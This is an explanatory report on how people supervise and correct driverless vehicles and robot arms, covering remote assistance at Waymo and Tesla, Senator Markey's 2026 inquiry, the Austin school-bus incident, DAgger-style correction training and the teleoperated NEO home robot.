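# Human supervision of capable robots, and why it may outlast the technical need for it

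## What it means to supervise a robot that can act alone

A driverless car detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and it stops. A person in a distant office looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. This example comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), by the engineering society SAE International, whose vocabulary much of the industry uses. SAE calls this arrangement *remote assistance*, in which a person away from the vehicle gives it information or advice while the vehicle keeps control of its own motion.

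Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how this works in the company's commercial taxi service. In one example, the cones at a construction site are in an unusual pattern, and the car's software asks a human agent which lane the cones close. The agent can watch live video from the outside cameras, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The software treats the answer as one more piece of information, weighs it against what the sensors pick up in the meantime, and can discard it.

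Cars are the best-documented use of "physical AI", a trade name for software that senses its surroundings and moves a machine through them. The machine may be a taxi, a warehouse arm, a tractor or a household robot. Such a system counts as deployed once it does routine work for customers, rather than running in a laboratory or a demonstration. Many deployed robots can finish a task with nobody touching the controls, but somebody is often still watching them or on call.

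### Where the supervisor stands

People supervise robots in one of three ways. A person *in the loop* approves each act before the robot performs it. A person *on the loop* lets the robot act without approval but watches and can stop it. A person *reachable on request* does not watch, and steps in only when the robot or a passenger calls for help.

These arrangements differ in what happens if the supervisor falls asleep. With a person in the loop, the robot stops. With a person on the loop, it keeps working, but nobody corrects its mistakes. With a person only on call, it keeps working until it meets a problem it cannot resolve, and then it waits.

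The *safety operator*, who sits in or beside the machine and can brake or take over, is on the loop. Remote assistants are available on request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) denies that its agents continuously monitor any vehicle, which is consistent with having about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000. *Remote driving*, which many people call teleoperation, lies beyond the human end of the scale. A distant person steers and brakes in real time, so there is no independent machine to supervise, and SAE does not count it as driving automation.

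Companies mix these positions, so a job title is a poor guide to what a supervisor does at any given moment. Several companies described their practices in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can advise a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla wrote that its staff normally give advice and use direct remote control, at up to 10 miles per hour, only as a last resort. May Mobility wrote that its agents can approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and that may fall outside its pre-approved behaviour. Those agents are in the loop for these few acts and on call for the rest of the trip. Zoox wrote that its staff are not "in the loop" until a request arrives, but also that they monitor the fleet.

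The definitions also differ on what the remote person is for. SAE gives the purpose as continuing the trip. BSI (2023), the vocabulary of Britain's national standards body, adds safety and comfort but excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. The safety engineer Philip Koopman takes the narrower view in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, arguing that frequent calls for help may be expensive but don't indicate danger. He worries instead about a car that should call but doesn't, because it is "driving confused without realizing it". Supervision on request is weak here because a person on call hears only about difficulties the software has recognised, while a person on the loop can catch errors it has missed.

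### The levels of driving automation

SAE's levels describe how engineers have divided the task, which determines how much work remains for a person. The *dynamic driving task* covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that together perform this whole task on a sustained basis. SAE uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5.

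| Level | SAE's name | What the system does while engaged | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | All of the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The rest of the driving, and supervision throughout |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watching the road and correcting the system |
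| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | Taking over when the system requests it, or when the vehicle evidently fails |
| 4 | High driving automation | Performs the whole task within set conditions and handles its own failures | No driving and no supervision |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Does the same wherever a typically skilled person could drive | No driving and no supervision |

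The "set conditions" are the *operational design domain*, meaning the places, speeds, weather, times of day and kinds of road that engineers designed the system for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits generally depend on what the technology can do, although SAE acknowledges in a footnote that a manufacturer may also set them for revenue or risk-management reasons.

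When a Level 4 system fails seriously or reaches the edge of its domain, it must bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. Ideally the car stops on the shoulder with its hazard lights on. Stopping in the traffic lane can also qualify, so "minimal" means the least risk available at that moment, which may still be substantial.

This automatic stop separates Level 4 from Level 3. A Level 3 system relies on a human to respond within seconds, and SAE notes that a car which relies on a remote person for this, even occasionally, does not meet the definition of Level 4. A car that can always stop by itself can still be Level 4 if it then requests advice on how to continue. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium's best practice, builds remote assistance on this sequence. Interiano similarly says that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's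 trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that such assurances assume the vehicle can always reach a safe stop without human guidance.

The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, so the level is not a grade of performance. SAE International says that no set of tests could conclusively verify the level. A Level 4 design remains Level 4 when a test car has a safety operator at the wheel, and even after it has made mistakes. A higher level also does not mean a more intelligent machine. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather solves a much harder problem.

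### When a robot is capable enough

For a given robot, task and setting, there is some point after which a supervisor no longer prevents enough harm, or rescues enough stalled work, to make a practical difference. The claim that supervision may outlast the technical need for it means that operators will often keep the supervisor well past that point, for reasons that have little to do with the robot's skill. The claim would be wrong if companies generally withdrew supervisors at about the time the robots stopped needing them, and even further from the truth if they withdrew them earlier, as they may have done in some cases.

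A robot may technically need human supervision to operate safely or to keep its service running. By Aurora's account, a truck parked beside the freeway is safe even if nobody answers its request for help. But it isn't delivering anything, so a company that says its vehicles drive safely without human help may still need that help to run its business.

Before a robot works with nobody in attendance, four things normally have to happen, and they tend to happen at different times:

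- The robot becomes able to do the task.
- Someone shows that it does the task safely, which takes long because serious accidents are rare and a fleet must travel very far before their absence means much.
- The law permits the robot to work unattended.
- The people around it (passengers, neighbours, co-workers) accept it.

This order isn't guaranteed. Permission can lag, as it has in London, where Waymo's cars had been mapping the city with a safety driver on board. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reported in November 2026 that the company had hoped to open a full service there by September, but had neither permit approval from the national vehicle agency nor operating guidelines from the city's transport authority. Acceptance can lag too, and Markey opened his inquiry into companies that already had vehicles on public roads.

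Waymo had offered driverless freeway rides in California for about a year, according to Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. As Kelety reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), three of the cars had driven into a construction zone the week before, and the department saw "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It suspended paid freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its taxis continued to run on city streets with nobody in the driver's seat.

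So the regulator judged the same company's cars fit to work alone on one road but in need of a safety operator on another. A robot can only be called "capable enough" for a given task, in a given place, at a given failure rate. Waymo claimed in its letter to Markey that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. That claim and the regulator's finding could both be correct, because an average over so many miles, most of them presumably on ordinary streets, can hide a poor failure rate in roadworks at freeway speed.

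Such figures are also limited as evidence about how long supervision should last, because Waymo's cars covered those miles with human agents on call. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the safety of the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged in combination. If he is right, a good record earned with help available does not show that the help was unnecessary. To find that out, an outsider would need to know how often people helped and what would have happened if they had not. According to Markey's office, all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. In its letter, Waymo treats the numbers as trade secrets but says that requests per mile have fallen and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. These claims may well be true, but nobody outside the company can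 check them.

### Two ways for regulation to lag

People on opposite sides of the argument over robots complain that regulation lags behind technology, and they often mean opposite things by it.

Sometimes a human supervises a robot that can act alone only because old rules require it. Legislators and engineers wrote most vehicle rules assuming that every vehicle has a driver. Zoox, an American company whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, operates under an exemption granted by the federal road-safety regulator. The remedy is to repeal, waive or rewrite the outdated requirement.

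Saying that the rules must catch up can also mean that new machines operate before anyone has written rules to protect the people around them. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and each company had in effect set its own limit on signal delay. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The office also cited a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. The remedy here is to add a requirement, so someone who says only that the rules must catch up could be asking for fewer duties or for more.

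Both kinds of lag occur, sometimes with the same vehicle. Zoox says in its letter that its exemption expressly permits remote guidance and comes with training and reporting requirements, so a single decision relaxed an old rule and imposed new duties. The effect of a missing rule also depends on what is allowed by default. In London, a driverless service cannot start without approval, so the missing rule keeps a person in the car. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, so each company decides how well its remote staff must see, hear and know the local traffic law.

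A person may keep supervising a capable robot for many reasons, and several can apply to the same robot. The robot may still need a person to keep it safe or finish the task, or nobody may have proved yet that it doesn't. The law may require an attendant. A company may want a human to answer for accidents, workers may bargain to keep the job, and customers may trust the robot more when someone is there. A supervisor may also cost less than the engineering needed to replace one, and the supervisor's corrections can be used to train the next version of the software.

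## How people supervise driverless vehicles

In Waymo's taxi service, the car's software decides when to consult a person. Waymo's February 17, 2026, letter to Markey describes the procedure in more detail than the letters from the other six companies he questioned.

### One request from start to finish

The software sends a request when more context might help it handle an ambiguous situation, and it may do so even when it could confidently continue. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the car is empty or clean. Requests for a path around an obstacle are among the hardest. Waymo's system assigns each request to an available agent certified for that kind of task. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines.

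The agent, who was not watching this car beforehand, opens the camera feeds and reads a question, often a narrow one such as which lane is closed by cones. Waymo explained in 2024 that the reply can influence the car to different degrees: an agent can mark a lane as closed and leave the rest to the software, request a particular lane, or propose a whole path. In one of the company's examples, a car on a narrow, blocked street has to make way for a truck, and the agent guides the car into a private driveway, which the software traditionally avoids.

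Meanwhile the software stays in control of the car. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds". The agent must spend most of that time looking and thinking, since the signal takes a fraction of a second. Often the software resolves the question before the answer arrives. Even when it still needs the answer, it may not act on it immediately. One of Waymo's videos shows a car that delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path. Once the car proceeds, the agent returns to a pool and may next help any other car in the fleet.

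Waymo says that if the connection fails, the car can drive on to a suitable place and pull over, and that if a whole centre goes down, another takes over its requests. If a car stays stuck, a roadside crew has to drive it away. This fallback helps passengers more than the traffic behind them. Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars during a San Francisco power failure in December 2025.

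A separate team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, it stopped in its lane. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. Somebody would still have to do this kind of work even if the software never needed driving advice.

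Waymo says its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests by itself, and argues that the raw number of requests is therefore not material. This is reasonable, because software that sends requests early and often will produce a high count even if it depends little on the answers. Outsiders would learn more from how often a car acts on a human answer and how often that answer is wrong, but Waymo publishes neither figure. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025. According to Waymo, the auditors looked at training, daily practice, and whether the agents' work counts as assistance rather than remote driving. Waymo does not mention any measurement of error rates.

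Motional, which runs robotaxis in Las Vegas, reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles has fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become much better at driving around such obstacles. It is unclear whether they need less help overall, because Motional does not publish the total number of remote interactions.

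### Tesla's remote staff and in-car monitors

Tesla's remote staff have more control over the vehicle. They too wait for a request from the car or a passenger, but Tesla's letter to Markey, dated March 26, 2026, lists commands that act directly on the car, including unlocking the doors, rebooting the system and moving it a short distance forwards or backwards. Tesla says they can drive the car only as a last resort, when it is stopped or moving at up to 2 mph and the software allows it. The software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows remote driving because a remote driver can move a badly placed car immediately, while a field worker or first responder would have to travel to it.

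Waymo has a weaker tool for a similar problem. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

The companies have differed more in whether anyone sits in the car. Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with safety operators on board, whom press reports call monitors. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced their removal in January 2026, but the removal seems to have taken until August. The evidence comes from RobotaxiTracker, a site run by Ethan McKanna, a student and former Tesla intern who analyses traffic cameras and public records. He described the site's previous two weeks of records to The Verge, and the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported his account in *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*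 (2026). That article and Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) both present unsupervised operation only as a possibility.

If those sightings are right, some Austin cars still had a person inside when Tesla told Markey in March that it had run a "fully autonomous" service there since the previous June. SAE's definitions allow that description, but a reader of the letter could easily have thought the cars were empty.

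Tesla's supervision of its robotaxis varies by location. It has run its Model Y taxis in Dallas without human monitors since April 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In California, all of its robotaxis had safety drivers behind the wheel in the second half of 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

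The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires crash reports on automated vehicles under a standing order and publishes them, although Waymo says that some companies redact the narratives. Comparing crash rates also requires the number of miles driven, counted separately for cars with and without a person inside. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla claimed more than a million unsupervised miles by September 3, 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo claimed more than 270 million driverless miles through July.

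A million miles can reveal a very bad system, but they provide little evidence about rare, serious crashes. Tesla's supervised miles in California don't provide that evidence either. *Understanding Robots* points out that a vehicle's performance with safety drivers won't necessarily predict its performance without them. If a safety driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the crash record doesn't include the software's mistake.

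### What the seven companies told Markey

Senator Markey's investigation is the broadest source on remote assistance in the United States, but it relies on the companies' own statements. On February 3, 2026, he sent 14 questions to each of seven companies, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His staff followed up by correspondence, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the results on March 31.

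The companies would not disclose how often their staff intervene, and they also said little when asked to list every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the matter as confidential, Tesla left the question out of its reply, and Aurora repeated that its staff only give advice. Zoox said its federal crash reports would show any role remote assistance had played.

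Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of remote staff had no US driving licence. It responded that its agents in the Philippines hold local licences, train on the road rules of the places they serve, and leave the most complex emergencies to the American team. It also decertifies agents who make a mistake until they have retrained.

The delay on the connection, or latency, varied a good deal. These are the one-way figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published:

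| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 milliseconds (median) | None published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 milliseconds (median) | None published |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | None published |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 milliseconds |
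| Aurora and Tesla | None published | None published |

The typical figures are less informative than the worst cases, because a connection that is usually fast may still fail when somebody needs it. Markey asked for the time from the car's request until a human begins to deal with it, but most of the companies gave only the time a signal takes to travel. At Waymo the whole exchange takes seconds, so the extra tenth of a second each way to the Philippines makes little difference.

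Markey's office accepted that a longer delay may be tolerable when a person still sits in the car, and cited Motional as an example. Motional and Uber later announced, on December 2, 2026, that they were removing safety drivers in Las Vegas, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

### Why delay matters less for advice

A remote driver steers by video that arrives late, and the driver's commands then take time to reach the car. If each delay is 150 milliseconds, the total is 0.3 seconds, not counting the driver's reaction time, and a car at 35 mph travels about 4.7 metres in that time. With delays of 250 milliseconds each, it travels nearly 8 metres. The driver also sees the result of each correction late, and so may steer too far and have to steer back.

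Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Driving slowly reduces the danger. A car covers about 1.3 metres during that delay at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, and less than 30 centimetres at 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's creeping tool.

Advice to a stopped car is different because the agent does not have to answer quickly. An agent can take several seconds to tell the car which lane the cones close, since the cones will still be there. The software also checks the road again before the car moves. Zoox argues on these grounds that its staff never have to respond in real time to prevent a collision, and that a robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicts with what is in front of it. Waymo likewise says it did not design its requests for advice as a way to avoid collisions.

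Markey's office replies that companies design their cars to pull over when the connection is poor, which it takes as a sign that the cars depend on timely human information. The cars do need that information to finish the trip, but the letters don't show whether they also need it to stop safely. His office concedes that no research has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

The companies' argument is weaker when the agent's answer concerns something that changes quickly. A school bus may switch on its red lights a second after the agent looks at it, making a correct answer wrong by the time the car uses it. The car then needs to detect the change itself.

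### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students in daylight and clear weather. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went past on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

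This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB calls the account preliminary and has not yet determined a probable cause. When the investigation opened in January 2026, CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that it could take 12 to 14 months, so a final report may not appear until early 2027.

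Markey's office suggested that the agent might have answered wrongly because they lacked a US driving licence or because a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation fits the NTSB's account very well. The agent was in one of Waymo's American centres, where the delay is shorter, and nothing in the account suggests that the signals changed between the question and the answer. The agent more likely misread the scene or the question, though investigators haven't said which, or how clearly the cameras showed the bus.

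All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office concluded that the incident "casts doubt on this claim". It does, but more for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it, the software can detect the cyclist and refuse, because it has its own evidence, which is better than the agent's. In Austin, the software sent the question because it had not determined whether the signals were active. It had no firm basis for overruling the agent, so it was likely to accept a wrong "No".

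Waymo's written promise is also narrower than it may sound. The company says it designed the car to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe". If the lane ahead was empty, the car may have detected nothing unsafe about driving on, even though doing so broke a law that exists because a child might step out. A more cautious design would weigh the harm from each kind of error, since waiting behind a bus with its signals off loses a minute or so, while passing an active bus could kill a child. Waymo could, for instance, require a second agent to agree before a car moves off in such a case.

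One incident cannot show how often agents give wrong answers or how many mistakes they prevent. Waymo told CBS News that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week and had not collided with anything in the incidents under investigation. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. The car might also have driven on even without an answer from the agent. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software because a defect could make a car pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. In another of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a pupil was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Nothing published so far indicates whether a remote agent played any part in that incident.

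### What regulators and Congress have done

Waymo said it had finished installing the corrected software by November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. The school district asked the company to stop operating during school bus hours, and the district says Waymo refused. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations it had identified came after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

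NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later violations. If human answers caused some of them, better software would prevent those only where it made the questions unnecessary. Otherwise, Waymo would have to change how it trains its agents, words its questions and checks the replies. The NTSB may recommend such changes but cannot order them.

Members of Congress have focused on where the agents are located. In February 2026, Carter (2026), a Republican congressman from Georgia, urged the Transportation Secretary to investigate the use of remote assistants abroad. According to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), a May 2026 bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require everyone who remotely assists, dispatches or drives a driverless commercial vehicle to be in the United States or its territories. There may be good security reasons for such a rule, but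 it would not have prevented the error in Austin, because the agent who made it was in Michigan.

Markey wants wider rules and has asked NHTSA to investigate the whole practice. He also promised a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, delay, and reporting. He does not want companies to dismiss these workers. In his letter to the agency, Markey (2026) called them an "important redundancy mechanism" that can introduce new risks without oversight.

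Senator Edward J. Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January, before he wrote to the companies. The act would make companies report the miles their vehicles travel and their unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Outsiders could use those two figures to work out how often the cars get stuck, but not how often a person gave a moving car an answer or whether the answer was right.

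## How people correct robots that handle objects

A robot that folds shirts or packs boxes fails far more often than a robotaxi, but its failures usually do little harm. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots on four tabletop tasks, including packing a pencil box and stacking rings on a peg. Before anyone corrected them, the robots succeeded in 23.8 per cent of attempts. No regulator would accept that rate in a car, even with a safety operator at the wheel, but when a robot drops a pencil, somebody can pick it up and let the robot try again.

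A person who corrects a robot arm normally does more than Waymo's agents, who answer a question and leave the car to move itself. The person takes control of the arm and performs the difficult step by teleoperation. An arm above a table can usually wait for this without endangering anyone, although it can sometimes drop a phone or hit somebody's hand. Safety standards deal with injuries separately.

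### The takeover loop

In a takeover, somebody notices a failure, control passes to a person, the person demonstrates what to do, and the robot resumes work.

Noticing a failure in time can be difficult. In *ALOE* (2026), a person watches each attempt and takes over when the robot is about to drop or damage a phone. If the robot merely fails or runs out of time, the person restores the scene to the point of failure and demonstrates how to finish. But a robot's *policy*, the trained program that turns camera images into movements, often commits to a short sequence of movements at once, so the arm may be partway through a bad motion before the operator can see the problem. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator wears a headset that displays the planned motion in the real workspace, which is meant to let them take over before the error.

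People also differ in how soon they step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other participants, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. The robot was a vehicle rather than an arm, and only five participants were experienced, but operators of robot arms may well differ in the same way.

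Handing control to a person can itself cause problems. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites research in which a mismatch at takeover made a robotic hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. *ROVE* therefore treats human takeovers as data of mixed quality.

After taking control, the person has to get the robot out of trouble and then do the step properly. *RaC* (2025) requires operators to record a recovery followed by a correction, and then ends the attempt. If the robot continued, it would start the next step from a position a person had helped it reach, which may not resemble the positions it reaches alone.

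Operators tend to keep control for too long when they have to press a button to give it back. *AutoIntervene* (2026) returns control to the robot automatically once the scene and the policy's next action resemble the original demonstrations again. Across seven tasks, this led to higher average success than manual switching. It also worked better than recording more full demonstrations, and required about 74 per cent less additional recording time.

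Liu and colleagues automate most of the correction process. A vision-language model, software that interprets images and text together, compares recent camera frames with the starting scene. If the robot has stalled without disturbing anything, a person demonstrates the task. If the robot has knocked something out of place, a separate recovery policy tries to put it right, and a person takes over only when that policy fails or has no suitable skill. After two consecutive interventions, a person performs the entire next attempt so the robot does not keep repeating the same failure.

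### Why copying a person is not enough

A correction rescues one attempt, but it is more valuable as training data. Engineers usually start by recording a person doing the task many times and training a policy to copy the recordings. A competent demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. After the policy's first mistake, the robot may be in a situation unlike any in the training data, where another mistake is more likely.

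Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how fast these errors can accumulate. *T* is the number of steps in the task, and ε is the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice at any one step, measured in situations the expert would have reached. The policy has *T* opportunities to make its first error, and in the worst case that error throws it off course for the rest of the task and causes up to *T* errors. The expected number of errors can therefore grow as *T* × ε × *T*, or *T*²ε.

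For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, this comes to 100² × 0.001 = 10 expected errors. A finer count would give about half as many, since the first error comes midway through the task on average, but this constant factor doesn't affect the argument. If the policy could recover after each error, it would make only *T*ε, or 0.1, expected errors. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected errors to 40 without recovery, but only to 0.2 with it.

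Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains the policy on situations that it has reached by itself:

1. An expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and its mistakes lead it into unfamiliar situations.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those situations.
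4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best in validation.

With DAgger, the expected number of extra errors grows as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most extra errors that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* stays small and the growth is linear in *T*. But if the robot drops a glass, nobody can undo the mistake, and *u* may be as large as *T*, in which case the growth is quadratic again.

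The comparison between 10 errors and 0.1 also assumes the same ε in both cases. DAgger's ε covers the situations that the trained policy reaches, including messy ones where it may well make more errors. The bound requires enough rounds of training, and longer tasks need more rounds. The real improvement could therefore be much smaller than a hundredfold.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve a policy trained by plain copying, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger, which used one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

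### Who decides when to intervene

A person would struggle to specify the right movement for a robot arm at every instant while the robot did something else, so many teams let the person take over instead. In *human-gated* DAgger, which *RoboCopilot* (2025) uses, the operator decides when to take control and when to give it back. In *robot-gated* versions, the software requests help when a measure such as its uncertainty or the novelty of the scene suggests trouble.

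A human-gated supervisor is on the loop and decides when to step in, while a robot-gated one is on call and waits for the robot to ask for help. Koopman's worry about cars that don't realise they are confused therefore applies to robot gating too, because a confused robot may not ask. Human gating requires someone to keep watching, but it produces information even when that person does nothing. *MILE* (2025) trains on the moments when a person could have intervened and didn't, on the reasoning that people step in when they think the robot is doing something wrong or is about to.

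Several short rounds of correction seem to work better than one long one. In simulation, *I3L* (2026) compared a single batch of 100 episodes with four rounds of 25, with retraining after each round. The four rounds raised success by 3.6 percentage points when the robot moved strawberries, and by 10 points when it opened a fridge or picked up a radio. Retraining exposes new mistakes, so later corrections address what the current policy gets wrong. Takeovers also became rarer and shorter, and they concentrated on the hardest parts of the task.

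*BEE* (2026) found that even good operators' corrections are reliable along some dimensions of an action and variable along others. Its method keeps the robot's policy close to the corrections only along the dimensions where they agree. The method succeeded in 91.2 per cent of attempts on average, against 57.5 per cent for the better of two rival methods.

### What corrections achieved in recent experiments

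*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence combined human corrections with the robot's unaided practice. One model estimates how many steps remain before the task succeeds. The training software uses this estimate to label each recorded action as positive or negative, depending on whether the action did enough to bring success closer. The policy learns from both kinds, and when the robot works, the software prompts the policy to produce positive actions. The engineers labelled every human correction positive because they assumed that experts make good corrections.

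In each of two rounds of box assembly, the robots made 600 attempts unaided and 360 with human corrections. Output per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. Under a ten-minute limit, the final policy succeeded at folding a box about 90 per cent of the time and at labelling it about as often.

For T-shirts and shorts, the team used no corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, the success rate exceeded 90 per cent and output had risen by half. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the success rate reached 97 per cent.

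So practice alone can remove a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone may not be enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, and experts do not correct consistently and can do little about subtler matters such as speed. The experiments without corrections still needed people to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and to reset the scene. The results, which are the company's own, do not show how much corrections contributed to box assembly, because the tasks learned without corrections were different.

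In newer results from Liu and colleagues, based on 20 trials per task, DAgger training raised average success from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5 per cent. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of the seven in the fourth.

The fall in takeovers is probably real, but seven episodes are too few to show that the robot no longer needed help. A robot that still needed help in a third of its attempts would go seven in a row without it about 6 per cent of the time. In a later session with four robots working at once, people were in control for 11 per cent of the total robot time.

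### Remote operators in the home

The clearest commercial example is NEO, a humanoid household robot from 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, describes how 1X sells human help as a feature called Expert Mode. NEO is meant to do simple chores by itself. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee in the United States uses a virtual-reality headset to guide the robot through it. Owners with a headset can also control the robot themselves.

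During a session, the employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about adult eye level. The employee can also hear what the robot hears, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The owner has to let the employee in each time, by voice or by phone, and lights at the robot's ears change colour while the employee is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot may not enter.

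These protections have limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring also does not affect sound. Only the owner gives consent, although guests and children may be in the room. Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) adds that hackers could take control of a machine that moves freely around the house.

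An owner must decide whether to let a stranger operate the robot in their home, and whether to let the recordings be used later for training. 1X says that the robot works without data sharing, so an owner can refuse the use of recordings. An owner who refuses the stranger gives up the harder chores, unless they operate the robot themselves.

Independent evidence about how much of a robot's work a person does comes mostly from journalists. At one of the first press trials, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. SMARTmania reports that a person controlled all of these movements. BGR estimates that NEO probably can't do a task longer than 30 seconds on its own.

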